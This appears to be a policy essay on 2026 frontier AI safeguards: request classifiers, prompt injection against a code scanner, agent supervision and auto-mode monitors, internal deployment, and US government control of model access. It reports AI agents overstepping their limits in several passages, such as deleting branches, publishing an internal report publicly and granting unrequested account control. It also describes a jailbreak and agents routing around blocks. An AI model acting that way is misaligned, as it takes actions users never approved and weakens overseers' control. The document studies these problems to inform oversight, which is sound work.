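| Fable 5 update, August 2026 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch |
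| Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Fable 5's previous safeguards |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | About 55% fewer blocks overall, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology | Fable 5.1 |

If these measurements are comparable, Fable 5.2 blocks about 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch (0.15 × 0.6). In cybersecurity, it blocks about 16% as many as Fable 5 did just before version 5.1 (0.4 × 0.4).

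Better detection does not explain all of these large improvements. Anthropic also described the Fable 5.1 change as a 60% fall in cybersecurity false positives, and attributed part of it to a new rule that let users look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. Changes in user behaviour could also reduce the number of blocked requests. If virologists give up on Fable, fewer virology requests are blocked even though the classifier is no better.

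According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, but robustness is harder to measure than false positives, because an attacker who gets past a classifier has no reason to report it.

The safeguards also affect work that has little to do with hacking or weapons. On a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Both use the same underlying model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap. The gap was smaller on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, where Fable 5.2 was less than one percentage point behind Mythos 5.2.

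Each remaining false positive may become a greater loss to the user as Fable improves, because the fallback has to stay weak enough to be safe. In November 2026, Fable's cybersecurity fallback was still Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had released two newer Opus models. The newest, Opus 5.5, would have been a poor choice because, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the document and needed the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable.

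Whether Anthropic should keep blocking most biology research depends on how much Mythos could add to a weapons programme. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's own tests. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants who worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. However, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's higher level of biological risk, which concerns help with new kinds of weapon. The results suggest that Mythos can save experts a lot of time but does not yet give them workable plans. They support some restriction on advanced research, but not a block as broad as the one in June.

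### Restricting the output instead of the request

Classifying requests is hard partly because users can type anything. A narrow interface, such as Anthropic's code scanner Claude Security, avoids much of this problem by limiting what users can ask for and receive. Businesses on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Claude Security without joining the Cyber Verification Program.

An administrator first turns the tool on, and a user then chooses a collection of code for Mythos to scan. Each suspected flaw comes with a standard category, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested repair. Anthropic says users who want to make the repair can do so in Claude Code, with any model their organisation can already use there. A person must approve every patch.

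Customers benefit from the stronger model. In an Anthropic test on 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5 without its safeguards rediscovered 81.3%. The difference is about 150 flaws, any of which an attacker might have used.

The interface doesn't allow conversation, so a user cannot ask Mythos to turn a flaw into an exploit or keep rephrasing a refused request until one version works. Someone who steals the user's account gets a code scanner instead of a general hacking assistant.

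The list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, who might upload stolen code or a copy of a popular open-source program. The attacker would have to write the exploit, perhaps with another model, but would know which flaws to target. Anthropic acknowledges that people can sometimes build exploits from vulnerability reports, or even from the patch that repairs a flaw.

The model may also be reading code that someone else wrote. An attacker could hide instructions to the model in a comment, a technique called prompt injection, to try to make it overlook a flaw or suggest a bad repair. Human approval helps only if the reviewer understands the patch well enough to notice the problem. Anthropic says that it and its partners check that the model stays within its intended task, but did not explain how in its announcement.

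A narrow interface works best when the developer can predict what users will need. It suits a company that wants a list of flaws to repair. It is much less useful to a penetration tester who wants to try an unusual idea, or a biologist who is still working out which question to ask.

### Keeping records for 30 days

By default, Anthropic keeps requests and answers for 30 days for both Fable and Mythos, including when customers reach the models through another company's cloud service. It does this because a classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over many. Anthropic can search these records for patterns across conversations and for false positives to correct.

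Anthropic says that it does not train models on this data, logs every time a person views it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. These limits reduce the risk to privacy but do not remove it, because confidential material stays on Anthropic's systems for a month, where a thief might steal it or a court might order the company to hand it over.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the secret questions. A hospital or law firm might have similar concerns about its records.

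Forrester's business analysis *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that Anthropic keeps some data for longer than 30 days. It also notes that the 30-day period matches one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and warns of "potential government visibility". This second point is weak because Forrester itself describes the order as being about access to models, and a matching number of days is little evidence that officials can read customers' conversations.

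Anthropic has since developed an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the records in a cloud system it controls, and Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on them there. By default, the customer carries out any human review. Anthropic began introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in stages in autumn 2026. Eligible customers who are still waiting for it may use Fable without any retention.

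Both arrangements protect privacy by giving up some oversight. The classifiers still apply to customers with no retention who don't yet have the new system, but Anthropic has no records to search for an attack that unfolded over several weeks. Once customers have the new system, their own staff will normally review suspicious activity. That could work well against a rogue employee, provided the reviewers are independent of that person, but it offers little protection if the company itself is misusing the model.

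## Can people supervise an AI agent while it works?

An AI agent is a program in which a model works towards a goal using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for hours. Classifiers that check a user's request are not enough to keep an agent safe, because a harmless request can still lead to a harmful action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, the separate lines of work that programmers keep on a shared server. Another tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic blames overeagerness, meaning the agents were trying to do the user's task but took steps the user had not intended.

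### Four ways to supervise an agent

The most direct way to supervise an agent is to require approval, so that it pauses before a risky action until a person allows or refuses it. The user can also put the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. A sandbox keeps working when nobody is paying attention, but someone has to change its settings whenever the agent needs access to something new. Logs let a person review the agent's actions afterwards, which helps explain an accident but comes too late to prevent it. An automatic monitor checks each action as it happens, blocks dangerous ones and calls in a person when necessary.

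Developers rely most on approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% restricted the agent's access, but only 20% logged or audited its actions.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout page and "clean up old branches". The developer can approve actions manually or use auto mode, in which a classifier handles most approvals.

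| Step | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's code | No check | No check |
| Edit files in the project | Developer approves | No check, because the developer can review and undo edits later |
| Run a test | Developer approves | Classifier allows it |
| Delete old branches from the shared server | Developer approves or refuses | Classifier blocks it, because the request was vague and the deletion permanent |
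| Finish | Developer reviews the new code | Developer reviews the new code |

If a developer must approve each of 60 edits and commands during an hour-long task, reading each request for 20 seconds would take 20 minutes, while glancing at each for two seconds would take two minutes. The requests arrive throughout the hour, so even a developer who reads them quickly cannot leave the agent to work alone.

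Auto mode avoids most of these interruptions. Its classifier first makes a quick check, which wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examines only the flagged actions and reduces that error rate to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the developer has to take over.

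The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

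### Why supervision is hard

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the work of people who oversee automated factories and aircraft. It notes that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

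Automation also takes away the practice a supervisor needs. Someone who only watches a machine gradually loses the skill to run it, but usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. She did not think better displays could fully solve the problem. If a computer makes decisions because it is better at them than people, a person cannot reliably check them.

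Approving actions is easier for a developer in one respect, because the agent pauses for approval. But judging the request may require understanding code the developer did not write. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 59% found understanding and reviewing such code very or extremely demanding.

Supervisors may also trust the machine too much and accept its recommendations despite evidence against them, a tendency called automation bias. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20%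 when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

The system was simulated and made more mistakes than most hospitals would accept, so these figures do not predict error rates in ordinary practice. But they show that expertise is only a partial defence. Explanations may not help much either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explaining a recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias and can even increase trust in wrong answers.

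### How often people approve requests

People who must approve many actions tend to stop reading the requests closely, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic originally reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. It is more worrying that about 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with the checks off.

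Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the 937 that auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with nearly 14% of the full set, so the two checks apparently tended to miss the same commands. A second officer can fail to add much under the two-person rule for the same reason.

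The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets customers give its agents longer tasks. But the gap is so large that auto mode probably still does better than people who approve requests with little checking. It compares less well with careful reviewers. Anthropic's earlier article called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action, and the company still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

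Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. This matters because an agent can read a password or delete a file without leaving any sign in the finished code.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The developers reported their own habits, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

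### Would standing rules help?

A user could set a rule in advance instead of answering the same question repeatedly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

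| Method | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|
| Approve every action | About 40% |
| Automated reviewer | About 46% |
| User's own rules | About 60% |

The rules did worst mainly because people avoided making firm ones. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once setup was included.

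People who approved every action did much better here than in Anthropic's experiment, and about as well as the automated reviewer. They had only 18 requests to judge, so they had less time to get tired, and a request to spend money is easier to understand than a shell command. Anthropic's result therefore may not apply to every kind of agent.

### Asking fewer and better questions

Many approval requests do not give people enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users let the agent proceed without asking for approval. In 31, the request did not explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine even though the script contains commands the user cannot see.

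For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. They recommend that requests for approval make clear whether the user can undo the action. They warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. They also recommend letting a user who refuses an action say whether the whole approach is wrong, since otherwise the agent may look for another way to do the same thing.

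*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes ways to keep supervisors alert. An employer could rotate people between tasks, look for signs of careless approval, and compare an agent's account of its work with the raw log. It could also make approval slower, but this might lead people to switch approval requests off.

It may be better to save people's attention for a few important decisions. Claude Code users approve almost every individual action, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four agents at once in auto mode, but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams.

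This approach depends on the automatic monitor, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if an alarm system stopped working properly. That question is becoming more pressing because frontier models are getting harder to monitor, as the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Many governments have required human oversight of algorithms without good evidence that people can provide it. At least 41 policies on governments' own use of algorithms require such oversight. If supervisors cannot do the job, the requirement may make a faulty system seem safer than it is.

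According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This legal category includes many uses of AI in hiring, education and policing, but probably not most coding agents. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though the developers' survey suggests that awareness alone does not make people more careful.

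The law is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, although these are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

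The two people need not be very independent. Both may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to the law's explanatory notes, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. If two people were wrong as often as the very experienced radiologists who received bad suggestions, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about 30% of the time. Checking faces is different from reading mammograms, but a second check clearly works better if the second person examines the evidence before seeing the computer's answer.

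Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but technical standards were late. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed it to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as biometrics and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

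### Models used inside AI companies

A company can let its staff use a new model before any customer does, and without the restrictions it places on customers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this "internal deployment" in *AI Behind Closed Doors* and write that its governance "appears absent". They acknowledge that little public information was available, so some companies may have had rules that outsiders could not see.

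Internal use can be riskier than public use because the model may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. Staff may also give it access to valuable systems or use it to develop the next model. Stix and colleagues worry that a model with harmful goals of its own could use that development work to gain resources and influence later systems without anyone noticing. They also fear that a company could gain great power before governments understood what it had built.

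Anthropic has described three actions that auto mode, the default for Claude Code inside the company, blocked during ordinary tasks. One agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website. Another tried to shut down about 2,000 units of running software, which would have destroyed AI training jobs in progress. A third needed only to let someone view billing information but tried to grant full control of the account. These examples show that the monitor can prevent serious accidents, but they are successes selected by the company, so they don't show how many accidents the monitor missed.

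A monitor of this kind also does not decide which employees should have the model or what they may use it for. Stix and colleagues recommend giving employees different levels of access, based on what each person needs and possibly on security clearance. They also recommend that companies test a model for hidden harmful goals before staff use it, and share the results with selected employees and government agencies. One internal body would oversee decisions to deploy a model, and a separate team would monitor its use and enforce the rules.

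Laws may already cover some of the ways companies use AI models internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that most could be read as applying to internal use, because "deploy" need not mean releasing a model to the public. It is unclear whether a regulator or court would accept that reading, and outsiders have little opportunity to discover how a company uses a model it never sells.

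## Should companies or governments decide who gets access?

Until the summer of 2026, AI companies chose for themselves who could use their most dangerous models. Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI vetted security researchers for its own programme. In June, the US government announced a voluntary scheme for sharing these decisions. Less than two weeks later, it used export controls to override one company's decision.

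### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a framework through which a developer could:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking abilities pass a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) with the help of a classified test;
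2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

The order calls the framework voluntary and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

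The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. The order also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Companies have less reason to seek out these customers because they may have little money and no staff trained to use the model.

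The president probably could not have made the scheme compulsory alone. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argued that a permit system would need either a new law from Congress or an existing statute, which the order does not invoke. But the Commerce Department did cite a statute when it wanted to stop a particular model.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions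 applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as a narrow jailbreak and said that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

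Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but many outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). But none of them could judge evidence that the government had not released. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that NSA reviewers also had concerns, and the NSA may know things about attackers that Anthropic and Stamos don't.

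The models came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique. It had also promised the government early access to future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research.

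The partial return was odd because, for several days, a foreign engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5 while nobody could use Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. This makes sense if the listed organisations were especially trustworthy, but Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners before the directive. The main difference was that the government now approved the list.

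### Is using a model an export?

Export controls usually concern goods and technology that leave the country. US rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this rule probably does not cover someone who only uses a hosted model, because the user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or code. In 2016 the Commerce Department wrote that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

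The department could reply that foreign users might imitate a model by collecting its answers. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself applied to foreigners from every country.

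One company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the directive on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Even if the legal theory is weak, the threat of a similar order remains useful to the government. A developer loses customers as soon as a suspension begins, whereas a lawsuit may take months, so a company may comply with an order it expects a court to reject.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

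OpenAI restricted access to its new models without waiting for an order. On 26 June, its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that, at the government's request, the company would release the models only to a small group of partners. About 20 customers got access at first. OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

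The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the models publicly on 9 July, after the administration approved the release. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for the company to resolve.

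| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Selected Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 June | No customers | Listed US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| 1 July | Public | Approved US organisations | Approved customers |
| 9 July | Public | Approved US organisations | Public |

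The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on 30 June, but on 9 July the model was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations. Anthropic was still working with the government on when to readmit its other partners, so their access still depended on informal government approval.

OpenAI complied because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks, but it did not want the process to become the "long-term default". It argued that government-approved lists keep the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted a phased launch, partly because it was uncertain how people might combine the model with other tools. But it objected to needing the government's approval for each customer and asked for a repeatable process instead.

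A repeatable process could still be slow. The 30 days in the executive order come before a model's release to trusted partners, and public release comes later. If a full 30-day review were followed by a partner stage as long as GPT-5.6's, which took 13 days, the public would wait about six weeks.

### The White House list and the unpublished framework

The government's role grew again in July. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval for their partner lists, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), an account of CNBC's reporting. Partners would be chosen through a new federal programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

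Officials finished the framework by 1 August, as the executive order required. On 4 August they went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but declined to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the 30-day review, developers would have to keep a model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it.

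Even the companies present apparently did not get to keep a copy of the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that they were essentially working from memory. It also found that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models.

That week, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. In their letter, they argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies also did not understand how to get on the list of trusted partners, though it described membership as one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America".

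The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The companies' own procedures now also involve government, as in Anthropic's joint reviews for Specialized Access.

### What companies and governments each get wrong

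A developer knows its model best. Anthropic could reproduce Amazon's findings, compare them with other models and train a new classifier in about two weeks. CAISI, by contrast, needed help from OpenAI's staff to evaluate GPT-5.6. A government knows more than a developer about foreign intelligence services and current attacks. It can also compare models from competing companies, and voters can remove its leaders.

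Companies also profit from deciding who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and pointed out that selective access lets the two companies limit dangerous capabilities while still making money from them. A security firm that is refused access may have to compete with one that has it, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to justify their choice to the firm they refused.

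Companies and governments would probably disagree even if both were honest and had the same evidence, because they bear different losses. The threshold for blocking is roughly *L*/*H*, the loss from a wrongful block divided by the harm from a missed attack. If a company counts only a tenth of *H*, because most victims of an attack are not its customers, its threshold will be ten times too high. An official who will be blamed for an attack, but who loses nothing when a product is withdrawn, might count only a tenth of *L* and set a threshold ten times too low. Their thresholds would then differ by a factor of 100.

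This simple model leaves out some pressures in the other direction. A catastrophe would ruin a company's reputation, and the Trump administration wants American AI to dominate the world market, so it also cares about withdrawn products. But the model fits the dispute over Fable 5, in which the government thought a flaw that Anthropic considered minor was reason to recall the product.

Officials may also have motives unrelated to safety. When the government approves customers individually, it can reward its friends. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies would compete for "political favors" instead of customers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

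Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this because it was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale. In July, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company. If the government owned part of one developer while approving the customers of that developer's rivals, it would have a commercial interest as well as a political one.

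There is no proof that favouritism affected any of the June or July decisions, but outsiders could not detect it if it had, because they have seen neither the criteria nor the reasons for each decision. The administration has also reduced what its own experts publish. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the executive order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story.

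The administration describes its role as cooperative. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, attributed the government's alarm to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks has a point, since a company that warns officials about its product's dangers should expect them to take an interest, but officials should still explain a ban.

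### Published rules and shared standards

Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process that is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". At the end of June it added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers.

As a start, Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria:

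- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it makes possible.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could find or obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low for capability gain, since weaker models could do the same things, and low for breadth. But it might score high for discoverability. Anthropic said it essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws, which is easy to think of. The proposal did not explain how to combine the four scores. That matters less here, because a technique that adds nothing to existing tools is not very dangerous, however easy it is to find.

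A shared scale would help even when people disagree about a score, because they would have to say which criterion they disagreed about. But the large companies writing this one have an interest in a lenient standard, so smaller firms and independent researchers would need a real say in it. The scale also measures only jailbreaks, so it does not determine which hospital or security firm should get a model first.

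The government could publish much more without giving secrets to attackers. The executive order requires the NSA's test to be classified, which is reasonable because a developer or an adversary could learn from the questions. But the order does not require the framework to be secret. The select agent rules, for example, are public even though the checks on each person are confidential.

The EU has also published rules. Its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office request information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI prefers this to access based on a secret threshold, but acknowledges that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. A voluntary arrangement may therefore let officials examine a model more closely, especially if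 the developer can trust them to keep its secrets.

### Small developers, open models and foreign users

The secrecy of the framework looks unfair to small developers, who cannot follow rules that only their larger competitors have read. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefings might struggle to decide whether to opt in. This may be less of a problem if the 30-day review applies mainly to large developers, since few small ones have a state-of-the-art model, but the framework does not define "state of the art". Small security firms are more likely to want early access to a model than to build one, so an unpublished list of trusted partners may matter more to them than the review.

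Open-source developers were also largely excluded from the discussions, but the framework does not cover their models. According to Axios, it explicitly exempts open models from restrictions after their release. This answers the objection that secret rules would burden open-source projects, but it also leaves a gap. The framework is strictest on models whose developers already have the most control, while a developer could avoid the review altogether by publishing the weights of a model with the same hacking abilities, which nobody could then withdraw.

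Users outside the United States have the strongest complaint. The June directive treated a British hospital and a Russian spy alike. Its partial reversal restored Mythos 5 only to organisations on an American list, although Anthropic had just extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries. Foreign customers cannot vote for the officials who make these decisions. RUSI warns that such cut-offs will encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on open ones, many of them Chinese. If so, the United States would lose influence over how people use AI, which would defeat part of the purpose of the restrictions.

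The government can reply that it is responsible for American security first, and that foreign access increases the risk that an adversary obtains a dangerous model. That could justify checking foreign organisations more carefully, but not excluding all of them, since an attack on an allied bank or software supplier can quickly harm American customers too. Fable 5 was also back within three weeks, so many users had only a short interruption. But a company planning to build its business on an American model has to consider that it can't know how long the next interruption will last.

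### May a supplier restrict the state?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raises the opposite question of whether a company may limit what a government does with AI. Earlier in 2026, talks on using Anthropic's models in classified settings broke down. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

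The case for the Pentagon is that elected governments, not companies, should set military policy. A commander also needs to know that a system will work in an emergency. Anthropic's ability to update or restrict its models makes trusted access programmes possible, but a military customer would see it as a danger.

On the other side, a seller can normally refuse terms it dislikes, and the buyer can go elsewhere. The Pentagon had alternatives. PBS reported that the Pentagon planned to give Elon Musk's chatbot Grok access to classified networks, and that Google and OpenAI had military contracts too. One company's refusal therefore could not stop the government from pursuing its policy. But if every capable supplier imposed the same limits, a few companies would be restricting what the state could do. Altman suggested that OpenAI and most of the field shared Anthropic's limits.

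Whatever the merits of Anthropic's limits, the designation went well beyond buying from a competitor. It is also hard to square with what the government did later. By May, the White House was moving towards working with Anthropic again because its models were "too powerful to ignore", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In June, federal agencies were among the organisations approved to use Mythos 5.

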